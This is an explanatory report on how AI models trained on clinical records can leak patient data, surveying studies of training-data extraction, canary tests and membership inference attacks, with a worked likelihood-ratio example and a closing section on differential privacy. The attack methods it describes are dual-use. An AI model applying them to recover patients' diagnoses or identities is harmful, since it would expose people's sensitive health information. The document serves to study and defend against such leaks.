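No published study appears to have run web-search agents on real de-identified notes and checked the answers against the patients' identities. Such a test would be difficult to run ethically because the agent's searches would reveal details from the notes to the search company. Researchers would also need to count false matches. In Wen and Li's tests, the right person sometimes appeared in an agent's search results but the agent still gave a wrong answer, and 81.6% of those wrong answers named another specific person. With a clinical note, such a mistake could attach a psychiatric diagnosis to someone who has never had one.

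An employer, a relative or an insurer may know far more about a patient than a stranger does, which can make the patient easier to recognise. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a language model fill in the masked details in 127 European court judgments. It restored about 15% of the details exactly when given the kind of information anyone might find on the web, and about 57% when given access to the original judgments. The second test is deliberately extreme, but a hospital employee who can open the original records is in a similar position. In a milder example, Sweeney notes that employers and lenders often know when someone was in hospital and roughly why.

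Before releasing notes, a hospital could search the local news for accidents, crimes and well-known patients from the same period and reword the passages that match. Rewording the mention of the footbridge collapse would make Ellen Parkinson much harder for a stranger to find and would have little effect on a study of hip surgery. Her neighbour might still recognise her from the note's description of a retired judge with a broken hip.

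## Can a model trained on clinical notes reproduce them?

An attacker who has a de-identified note can search it for clues to the patient's identity, but one who can only query a language model must first get the model to produce a note. This can work if the model has memorised its training notes, meaning that it retains particular records that someone can extract.

Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, apply a standard definition of memorisation to patient records. A model has memorised a passage from its training data if it generates the passage word for word when given the text that directly preceded it, choosing the most probable token at each step. For example, a model given "brought her in after the" might continue with "footbridge collapse there that morning".

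Testing a model with the true opening of a note assumes that the attacker already has part of the note, which few outsiders do. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) therefore distinguishes discoverable memorisation, which researchers can draw out with true openings from the training data, from extractable memorisation, which an attacker can draw out without access to that data. True openings usually draw out more. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, used both methods on one model and found 5,628 memorised passages. True openings drew out 5,010 of them, and prompts written without the training data drew out 2,417.

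A model's output can match a patient's record without the model having memorised that text. Suppose an attacker's prompt gives Ellen Parkinson's name, her admission date and one of her drugs, carbidopa-levodopa, and the model's output matches her record in four places.

| Text in the output | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Ellen Parkinson" | The model repeated the prompt |
| "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath" | Templated text that appears in thousands of notes |
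| "Parkinson's disease" | A good clinical guess, since the drug treats this disease |
| "Acquired haemophilia A" | Memorisation, since nothing in the prompt suggests such a rare disease |

Software can fairly easily filter out repeated prompts and common templates. A good guess is harder to tell from memorisation, because a useful medical model should make good guesses. One solution is to give the model similar prompts about patients whose notes were not in its training data. If it performs equally well on these prompts, it is probably guessing.

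### Copied notes and planted secrets

Language models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and hospital notes are very repetitive. Doctors often start a new note by copying the previous one and editing it. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million clinical notes duplicated earlier documentation. If Ellen Parkinson stayed in hospital for two weeks, dozens of notes might mention that she has haemophilia and is a judge.

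Slightly editing repeated text does little to reduce memorisation. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-duplicate can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Software that removes only exact duplicates from the training data would leave near-duplicates in.

To measure memorisation without confusing it with guessing, researchers plant random secrets, known as canaries, in the training data. No amount of medical knowledge would help a model predict a random four-digit code, so a model that prefers the right code must have retained it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced this test and a score called exposure. The researchers rank all possible codes by how probable the model finds them and calculate

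exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code).

With 10,000 possible codes, the true code has an exposure of 13.3 if it ranks first, 6.6 if it ranks 100th, and 1 if it ranks in the middle. The score is therefore sensitive to weak traces that would never appear in the model's ordinary output.

Whether a model can recall a canary, a secret planted in its training data, depends heavily on how researchers plant it, as Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) showed in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They trained models to rewrite emails, some of which ended with a secret code. When the original email showed the code, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it later without seeing it, even after many repetitions. When the researchers blanked out the code in the original but left it in the rewritten version, the model had to memorize the code, and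 recall could become reliable.

The trace a canary code left also depended on the other codes in the training data. Codes that appeared only twice left a clear trace when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but almost none when every code appeared twice. Codes that appeared late in training were also easier to recover. A hospital that plants one set of canaries and recovers none therefore can't assume that its patients' details are equally safe.

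### Early tests on BERT

The first attempts to extract patients' details from a clinical model mostly failed. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models on notes from the MIMIC-III collection, with invented names where the real ones had been. They then probed the models to find out which named patient had which condition, but did no better than guessing from how common each condition was.

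Patients' names were rare in these notes, so the training data rarely linked a name with a disease. BERT is also a poor target for extracting notes because it fills in missing words rather than writing whole notes. Lehman and colleagues warned that models built to generate text might leak more.

### A model trained on 378,035 identifiable notes

In June 2026, researchers from Stanford and MIT published the most detailed test so far of a model trained on clinical notes, *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026). They took Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with about nine billion parameters, and trained it further on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices across the United States. The notes still contained the patients' names, dates and other identifiers.

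Every patient's record included at least one of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion. The researchers chose these patients because a leak could hurt them most. They simulated attackers with six levels of knowledge, had the model write a note about each patient, and checked whether the note revealed the diagnosis. If a prompt would have revealed the diagnosis, they removed the drugs that gave it away or excluded the patient.

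This table gives the AUROC for recovering a diagnosis, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages for the last two rows come from the published scores for each diagnosis.

| What the attacker knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same details and the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
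| The same details, the name and some of the patient's drugs | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Visit details: name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor and location | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Visit details and the reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Visit details, the reason and the doctor's account of the illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Given only public details, the model did no better than chance on any of the six diagnoses. It did much better when also given details of the visit, which a billing clerk, a member of the household or anyone who sees an appointment reminder might know. This matters particularly for HIV and abortion, because the person a patient most wants to hide the diagnosis from may live in the same home.

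When given visit details, the model also copied at least 30 consecutive tokens exactly from the patient's training notes in 95.9% of its outputs. These outputs drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's notes, so details of one appointment could bring up text from several others. The copied share of the output rose from 4.8% with public details to 85.6% when the attacker knew the most.

### What an AUROC of 0.91 means for patients

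Ronaghi and colleagues calculated the AUROC of 0.91 only from outputs that clearly stated or denied that the patient had had an abortion, so it does not mean that the model revealed 91% of abortions. There were 76 such outputs among 200 patients, and 62 for HIV. Together, the published scores and percentages imply the following counts for an attacker with visit details.

| Among 200 patients in the training data | Abortion | HIV |
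|---|---|---|
| Patients with this in their record | 101 | 91 |
| The output correctly revealed it | 58 | 31 |
| The output wrongly denied it | 6 | 18 |
| The output didn't settle the question | 37 | 42 |
| Patients without it whose output wrongly claimed it | 1 | 0 |

The model revealed about 57% of the abortions and 34% of the HIV infections. Its positive answers were dangerous because they were almost always right. They would probably be somewhat less reliable in actual use, because about half of the test patients had the diagnosis in question, far more than in an ordinary medical practice. The estimates are also somewhat uncertain because the numbers were small. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is 0.84 to 0.98 for abortion and 0.70 to 0.93 for HIV.

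Ronaghi and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge what each output revealed. A person checked 300 outputs and found that 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly because it had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. The researchers then reviewed every positive verdict of this kind by hand and reversed 82% of them. The scores above include these corrections.

### Guesses, templates and overtraining

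A name and a date of birth reveal a patient's likely sex and age, and a doctor's name might suggest a specialty, so the model could have guessed some diagnoses. To check this, the researchers ran the same test on patients whose notes were not in the training data, matched to the first group on age, sex and number of notes. With visit details, the average AUROC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data. The gap was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV, so the comparison patients' scores were about 0.62 and 0.50. With less information, the average gap was never more than about 0.02.

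The control group is the strongest part of the study because it shows that most of the leak came from the training notes. The two groups were less well matched for HIV. The sex ratio among patients with the infection differed noticeably between the groups, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Much of the copied text was harmless. With visit details, 36% of the copied tokens were templated, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have. In the section that reviews symptoms by body system, about 87.5% were templated. Ronaghi and colleagues also found that 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and concluded that counting exact matches greatly overstates the harm.

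That conclusion is right for headings but goes too far for passages that occur in several patients' notes. One of the paper's examples of such a passage is a diagnosis of major depressive disorder. Even if the wording is common, an output that attaches it to a named patient reveals something about that patient. Discounting only the templated text would be safer.

Copying text from earlier notes into later ones probably made the leak worse. Of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. The study did not include a model trained without the copies, so it doesn't show how much difference they made.

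The length of training may also have affected how much the model leaked. The researchers tested the model after it had gone through all the notes three times. Its errors on new patients' notes were lowest after the first pass and then rose, while its errors on the training notes kept falling. This pattern usually means a model is learning its training examples too closely. A developer who wanted the most useful model would probably have stopped earlier, and that model might have leaked less.

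### Would de-identification have stopped the attack?

The attack works because the model has seen a patient's name, date of birth and visit dates beside her diagnoses. If software had replaced all the names and dates before training, nothing on Ellen Parkinson's appointment reminder would match the notes, and the attack might fail. Ronaghi and colleagues leave that experiment to future work, but they acknowledge that their results may overstate the risk for hospitals that de-identify notes first.

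The attackers who knew only public details did not have the patient's name, but the model had still trained on the names. The near-chance result is therefore weak evidence about a model trained without names.

De-identification would also have to work on nearly every note. Patients in this study had an average of 14 notes each. Even if each note named the patient only once, 99% recall would leave about 13% of patients with their name in at least one note, assuming misses are independent. The model could then associate that name with whatever else the note contained. An attacker might also use a cue that the software leaves in place, such as the footbridge collapse.

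### Fine-tuning on hospital records

Many hospitals would fine-tune a model for a particular task rather than train it to continue notes. They would give it pairs of inputs and correct answers, such as a patient's record and the final diagnosis. The model might then be less likely to retain a name that appears in the record but never in the answer.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could extract names from models trained at a Munich hospital. The models were trained on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, and the names appeared only in the inputs. The simulated attacker had the 50 tokens before each name and, in a stronger version of the attack, the name's first letter as well.

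This table shows how often each model completed a name correctly in the stronger attack, with the number of different names in brackets. The researchers ran the same attack on the original models, which had not been trained on the summaries.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
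| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

Llama 3.1 8B completed 48 names correctly after fine-tuning on the summaries, but it had completed more before, so the count does not by itself show a serious leak. The model could presumably complete names before fine-tuning because many German names are common and easy to guess from a first letter. Only the smaller models completed more names after fine-tuning, but the increase for Llama 3.2 1B came from repeating the same 15 or so names, and its average over several training runs was about 46, half the figure in the table.

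Without the first letter of the name, Llama 3.2 1B completed one name before fine-tuning and one after. In a smaller test on 2,553 pathology reports, it completed none either time. Fine-tuning did increase the model's confidence in the names in the discharge summaries, but these results are weak evidence that an outsider could recover a particular patient's name from such a model.

A name's frequency in the summaries was also a poor predictor of how often the model produced it, explaining less than a quarter of the variation. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. This fits the OpenAI result that models retain a secret much better when training requires them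 to recall it.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, found more copying. They fine-tuned two models to diagnose patients, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health that still contained identifiers. They then gave each model the opening of a record and counted how often its continuation matched at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

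| Model | 50-token opening: before | 50-token opening: after | 500-token opening: before | 500-token opening: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 7.2% | 28.2% |
| Med-Llama-3 8B | 0.0% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 30.5% |

The untuned models had not been trained on the records, so their matches of 7% to 9% must come from templates, text in the prompt or chance. Fine-tuning accounts for the matches above that level, although some of these may come from learning Yale's templates better. An attacker who has 500 tokens of a patient's record already knows a lot about the patient.

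In 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama 3 model reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Li and colleagues checked each against the original record, but their main results do not include the untuned model's count for comparison. The Munich study shows how much such a comparison can matter. A model could produce some of these matches by repeating an age from the opening of the record or guessing a common date. The names are more worrying, though the published example is the name of a doctor who signed a report.

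Li and colleagues also reviewed 200 outputs that overlapped with the records and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed. They take this as evidence that de-identifying the records first might not be enough, but 23 of the 30 were statements of the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor does not require hospitals to remove. The 98 other sensitive details they found support their argument better, because they included drug and alcohol use, family circumstances and unusual treatments, which de-identification software would normally leave in the text.

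Stopping the training early would have reduced the copying but not prevented it. Unlike the Stanford and MIT model, Med-Llama-3 memorised records while its accuracy on new patients was still improving. Its copying had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, but its accuracy kept improving until the seventh. With 100-token openings, 7.5% of its outputs contained copied text after the seventh pass and 11.6% after the tenth. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3's first diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%, so a hospital would have good reason to do it.

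Li and colleagues distinguish harmful memorisation of patients' details from useful recall of clinical guidelines and from recall of standard disclaimers, which does little harm or good. Later training does not reliably erase memorised text of any of these kinds. After fine-tuning on medical exam questions, a model called Meditron still reproduced most of the guideline passages it had memorised. If the same is true of patient notes, a hospital can't stop a model from reproducing them just by training it on other data.

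### Models trained on de-identified records

Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained partly on the de-identified notes in MIMIC-III. When they gave it the first 50 tokens of a note, 15.3% of its continuations matched at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. The rate was 0.1% for a smaller version of Llama 2, the general model Me-LLaMA is built on.

De-identification therefore does not stop a model from reproducing clinical text. It may still prevent the most direct harm, because a stranger who knows only a patient's name has no text from the note to prompt the model with. Some of the copied text was probably templated, and the attacker needed the real opening of a note. But if Ellen Parkinson's note were in a de-identified collection used for training, the model might reproduce the part about the footbridge, and anyone who recognised the story would learn her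 diagnoses.

Other models learn from structured records, which describe each patient as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. Two studies tested such models on the de-identified hospital records in MIMIC-IV, and their results seem at first to disagree.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tried to recover three kinds of sensitive diagnosis from the EHRMamba2 model: infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. The AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62 with only demographic details such as age, and rose to between 0.72 and 0.75 with the first 50 codes of a patient's record. The model's closest reconstructions of whole records consisted mainly of routine laboratory tests with normal results.

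The higher scores could come from memorisation or from ordinary medical inference, because 50 codes reveal a great deal about a patient's health. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, which the researchers accept as a reasonable inference. They were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. But a doctor might also consider alcohol when a patient of that age falls repeatedly.

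To test whether the model had memorised a patient or learned only general patterns, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and left the other codes alone. If the model stopped predicting the diagnosis, they took this as a sign of memorisation. This test is hard to interpret because many diseases become more or less common with age. In one of their examples, the predicted chance of alcohol abuse fell for older patients, as it would in a model that had learned only general patterns.

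Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, made a more informative comparison. They trained a small model on the records of 228,508 patients, then ran each test on both those patients and others from the same collection. Given 320 to 400 tokens of a record, the model reconstructed the next 100 tokens only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurately for patients in its training data. More context improved its predictions for both groups, so the rising scores in the EHRMamba2 study could be largely due to medical inference.

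The audit also tested whether the model would reveal diagnoses of depression. The researchers gave the model just enough of the start of a patient's record to distinguish it from every other record in the training data. At its most accurate stage, the model predicted depression in 16.4% of attempts for training patients who had the diagnosis and in 16.8% for similar patients outside the training data. But the short openings contained few clues, and some diagnoses may have come too late in the record for the model to reach them.

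The third test used canaries, which were random labels, A or B, that the researchers attached to the end of each patient's record before training another model on the records. The model recovered the labels of training patients with an AUROC of 0.549, slightly but clearly better than guessing, and did no better than chance on other patients. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, the researchers also deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients. That model recovered the labels almost perfectly and, given enough context, could reproduce nearly all of the next part of a patient's record.

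Stibbe and colleagues conclude that the full model had retained a little about its patients but that none of their attacks could reliably reconstruct a record. This is reassuring for similar models, but it can't be applied to a model like Qwen3.5-9B, which the Stanford and MIT study used. Stibbe and colleagues' model had about 50 million parameters for 290 million training tokens, while Qwen3.5-9B had nine billion for one billion tokens, or roughly 50 times as many parameters per token. Larger models generally memorise more. For example, when given 50-token openings from clinical guidelines, the largest version of Meditron copied about twice as often as a version a tenth of its size.

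Averages can also hide a few patients whom a model has memorised well. Few of the labels in the canary test produced a confident correct answer, which suggests that such patients were rare. But those labels were random, unlike medical histories, and a patient with an unusual record could be easier to memorise than the average suggests.

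## Can an attacker tell whose records trained a model?

An attacker may be able to tell that a patient's record was in a model's training data even if the model never reproduces the record. Models tend to make slightly more confident predictions about records they have trained on than about similar new ones. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a copy of a record uses this difference to judge whether the model trained on it. The attack also works on a model that outputs only a number, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia.

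### When membership discloses a diagnosis

Membership is most revealing when all the patients in the training data have something in common. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* gives the example of a dataset in which everyone has HIV. Anyone who learns that a patient's record is in it also learns the diagnosis. Every patient in the Stanford and MIT study had at least one of six sensitive conditions, so membership alone would reveal that a patient had at least one of them.

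Learning that a patient's record trained a model can reveal a disease that the attacker's copy of the record doesn't mention. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A routine blood test may not show that someone has cancer, but the test's presence in that model's training data would. TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) describes how an insurer could learn that a tumour model was trained on a former patient's data and charge that person more, years after the cancer has gone.

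If a hospital trained a model on all its notes, someone who already had Ellen Parkinson's discharge note would learn almost nothing by finding out that it was used. But if the hospital had used only notes from patients in its alcohol treatment programme, that person would learn that she had been in the programme, which isn't in the note.

### The likelihood-ratio test

In the simplest attack, the attacker checks whether the model's loss on a record is low. For text, this is the same −log(p) loss that developers use to train taggers, averaged over the tokens. But a note full of standard phrases has a low loss in almost any model, so the attacker would often mistake it for a training record. The attacker could also miss Ellen Parkinson's note, because the words describing a footbridge collapse are hard to predict even after training.

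The likelihood-ratio attack, set out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), adjusts for how hard each record is to predict. The attacker trains reference models, some with the record and some without it, and measures the loss of each on that record. A normal distribution approximates each group of losses, so the attacker needs only two means and two standard deviations. The attacker then measures the target model's loss and calculates

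ratio = p(this loss if the record was in training) ÷ p(this loss if it was not).

If the two distributions are accurate, no other test that uses the same loss can find more training records at the same rate of false alarms.

Suppose that the expected loss on Ellen Parkinson's note is 1.0 if the model trained on it and 2.0 if it did not, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The target model's loss is 1.0. The ratio is then

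1 ÷ exp(−(1.0 − 2.0)² ÷ (2 × 0.5²)) = exp(2) ≈ 7.4.

This loss is 7.4 times as likely if the note was in the training data as if it was not. The probability that the note was in the data also depends on how likely that was before the attacker saw the loss. If the chance was 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 7.4:99, which is a chance of only about 7%.

| Observed loss | Ratio | Chance of membership, starting from 1% | Chance of membership, starting from 50% |
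|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 36% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 7.4 | 7% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.1% | 12% |

An attacker who knows that the hospital treated a patient, and that it used half of its patients' notes, would start by estimating a 50% chance that the model was trained on hers. A stranger choosing names from a public register would start with a much lower estimate.

For two normal distributions, the AUROC is Φ(difference in means ÷ √(sum of the variances)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In this example it is 0.92, which would count as a strong attack. But if few of the candidate records were in the training data, most of the records the attacker flags could still be false positives.

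The original attack used more than 100 reference models, but according to Knolle and colleagues, a newer version needs only one or two. A hospital can also get a rough warning without running the attack, by comparing the model's loss on new records with its loss on training records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of the first to the second is strongly related to the attack's success.

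### Near-perfect success for a few patients

Knolle and colleagues measured how well an attack worked on each patient, whereas most earlier studies measured it across a whole dataset. They used seven datasets, two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. About 100 models had trained on any given record and about 100 had not, so they could calculate an AUROC for that record alone. They gave each patient the score of their most exposed record, since recognising one record is enough to reveal that the patient's data was used.

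On average across all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients, and for some of them the attack was almost always right. If one patient in 1,000 has an AUROC of 1 and everyone else has 0.5, the mean is only 0.5005. Chance does not plausibly explain the highest scores, because with 100 models trained on a patient's data and 100 trained without it, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is only about 0.04.

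Larger models generally put more patients at risk. For the skin photographs, no patient had an attack AUROC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model. One in 10,000 patients did with a larger model, one in 1,000 with a still larger one, and one in ten when that last design was given sharper images. The last increase probably came more from the detail in the images than from the number of parameters. The models that put more patients at risk were also better at diagnosis, so a hospital can't avoid the risk by choosing the most accurate one.

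Small groups of patients were often the most exposed. Among the riskiest 1% of emergency department records, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often than in the whole dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often, and patients with cancer 18% more often. Mammograms with suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common among the riskiest records as in the whole collection, even though the models were trained only to predict breast density. A model may have to learn a rare pattern from a handful of records, rather than the thousands available for a common one. Ellen Parkinson's rare bleeding disorder could put her at higher risk for the same reason.

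The researchers also tried a more realistic attack on two public chest X-ray models, using a single ready-made reference model. The attack achieved AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65, but the training and comparison images came from different hospitals, so these scores may partly reflect differences between hospitals.

All of these were diagnostic models or similar classifiers, and none generated text or read clinical notes. Knolle and colleagues expect their method to work on generative models with little change, but training hundreds of large language models would be very expensive. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle plans to study generative models next. The results show that a low average is poor evidence of safety, but a hospital can't yet use them to estimate how many patients a language model would expose.

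### Attacks on models trained on notes and records

In an early test on clinical notes, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024, *De-identification is not always enough*) trained a classifier on de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. For each summary, it gave a probability for each of 50 common diagnosis codes. To attack the classifier, they trained a second program to tell from those probabilities whether a summary had been in the classifier's training data.

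They also tested synthetic notes. GPT-3.5 wrote each one from a list of key phrases taken from a real summary, and the researchers trained the classifier on these notes. The attacker had to identify which real summaries the synthetic notes were based on.

| Notes used for training | F1 for diagnosis codes | AUROC of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8,066 real summaries, up to 4,000 tokens each | 0.71 | 0.79 |
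| 4,033 real summaries, up to 3,000 tokens each | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 4,033 synthetic notes | 0.66 to 0.68 | 0.71 to 0.74 |

The synthetic notes protected patients only slightly better than the real notes did. This is unsurprising, since each nearly paraphrased one patient's summary and kept the key phrases in their original order. Notes generated from simulated patients, such as MedDeID's, would not have this problem.

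The AUROC of 0.79 is close to a worst case. The second program learned from labelled examples of the classifier's own training notes, whereas an outsider would have to build an imitation of the classifier from similar notes. Sarkar and colleagues also had no classifier trained on notes with identifiers for comparison, so their results show that de-identification did not prevent the attack, but not whether it made the attack harder.

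Attacks on a language model have been less successful. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, which answers questions about patients' records. Its developers had fine-tuned it on de-identified hospital data from MIMIC-IV. The study compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Llemr's training data with 10,000 that it had not trained on. The average loss was 1.96 for the training pairs and 2.22 for the others, a much smaller gap than in the worked example above.

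The AUROC was 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the new pairs, the attack found 1.46% of the training pairs, or 146 correct flags for every 100 wrong ones. If an attacker started with a 1% chance that a pair was in the training data, a flag would raise that chance to only about 1.5%.

It is unclear how much of even this small signal came from training. In *Osler*, Balachandran (2026) trained two models partly on MIMIC-IV and ran a similar attack on them. The models choose between possible answers to clinical questions. The table also gives the models' scores before this training.

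| Model | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osler-9B | 0.541 | 0.588 | 0.047 |
| Osler-4B | 0.540 | 0.564 | 0.025 |

The original models did better than guessing because the training records came from before 2014 and the comparison records from later, so the two groups differed in wording and in the kinds of patient. A score of 0.54 can therefore arise without memorisation. Nemecek and colleagues did not report a score for Llemr before fine-tuning. Stibbe and colleagues avoided this problem by planting random labels in patients' records, so their results are better evidence that a model can retain a little information about the patients in its training data.

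The Llemr and Osler tests may also understate the risk, because neither compared the loss on each record with the losses of reference models trained with and without that record, and neither looked at individual patients. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes a stronger attack, which focuses on the tokens that are hardest for a model to predict and compares the model's probabilities with those of another model. The attack reached an AUROC of about 0.73 on two small language models fine-tuned on the Asclepius medical dataset, about 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the best older attack.

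Results also vary with the training data. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), one standard attack on Llama 3.2 3B identified 41.2% of the training examples from one medical dataset but 2.4% of those from another, both at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A hospital would therefore have to test its own model on its own notes to estimate this risk.

### What the attacker must already have

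According to TUM, an attacker needs access to the model, a record to test, and computers running models based on similar data. The attacks described above also require the model's probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

Of the things an attacker needs, the record is often the hardest to get. A hospital employee, an insurer or a thief with stolen files might have Ellen Parkinson's note, but her neighbour probably would not. Ronaghi and colleagues point out that earlier privacy tests of clinical language models mostly assumed that the attacker already had at least part of the note.

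An attacker does not always need an exact copy of a patient's record. In Knolle and colleagues' emergency department data, some patients remained highly exposed when the attacker had only 20 details, including age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. Nemecek and colleagues' attack performed no differently when the questions and answers were reworded. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's records also shifts a model's predictions for that patient's later records, even if their health has changed. The paper mainly addresses the wrong diagnoses this could cause, but it suggests that an attacker might succeed using a newer record than the one used in training.

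Removing identifiers does little to stop an attacker who has the original note from testing whether it was used in training. If a hospital trained a model on the cleaned version of Ellen Parkinson's note, the attacker could remove the same categories of identifier, since the list of categories is public, and test the model on the remaining text. If the hospital had used surrogates, the attacker would not know that her name had become "Joan Whitlock", but the haemophilia, the fracture and the footbridge would still match the training text.

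In *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails for Pseudonymizing*, Vakili and Dalianis (2023) measured how much such a mismatch matters by attacking a BERT model trained on MIMIC-III notes with invented names. The AUROC was 0.882 when the attacker's sentences contained the same names as the training data and 0.865 when the researchers replaced every name with a different one, so changing the names made very little difference. Both scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose only training sentences that contained names but did not select the comparison text in the same way.

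Vakili and Dalianis conclude that membership inference is a poor way to measure the benefit of replacing names, since the attack worked almost as well when the model had no real names to leak. Sarkar and colleagues read the same result as evidence that replacing names does not protect against membership inference. Both are right, because leaking a patient's name does a different harm from revealing that their record was used for training. Replacing the names stops the model from learning that Ellen Parkinson has haemophilia, but someone who already has her note can still test whether it was in the training data. If knowing that it was would reveal a diagnosis, the hospital needs a protection that covers the whole record, such as differential privacy, or strict limits on who can use the model.

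## What else can protect patients when removal is incomplete?

After removing every identifier its software can find, a hospital can further protect patients by limiting how much a model learns from any one person, training on invented notes, controlling who uses the model, or keeping the notes on computers it runs itself. Each measure helps protect against only some kinds of leaks.

### What differential privacy promises

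Suppose that a hospital trained a model twice, once with Ellen Parkinson's note and once without it. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires both runs to be almost equally likely to produce any particular model, so nobody can learn much about her note by studying the result. Formally, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

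P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) allows for a tiny chance that the limit fails, and studies often set it to 0.00001.

Leaving δ aside, differential privacy ensures that a membership inference attack can multiply by at most e^ε the attacker's odds that a patient's data was used in training.

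| ε | Odds grow by at most | Highest possible certainty, starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 7% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 times | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% | Over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 50% sure can become at most 73% sure, but at ε = 8, an attacker who starts out only 1% sure could become about 97% sure. Real attacks usually fall far short of these limits, but a vendor's claim of differential privacy guarantees very little unless the vendor states ε.

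The *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), by Near, Darais and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST, are meant to help organisations judge claims such as a vendor's guarantee that re-identification will be impossible. No formula can determine the right ε for a hospital, and *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* calls the choice a matter of policy.

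### Noise added during training

*PrivMedChat* (2026), which describes a private medical chatbot, explains the usual training method. For each example, the software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients in a batch, adds random noise in proportion to that limit, and then updates the model.

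A footbridge collapse is hard for the model to predict, so Ellen Parkinson's note might produce a gradient five times the permitted length. The software would shrink the gradient to a fifth of its length, and the noise would hide much of what was left. This also makes rare diseases hard to learn, because the model can learn about them from only a few patients' notes.

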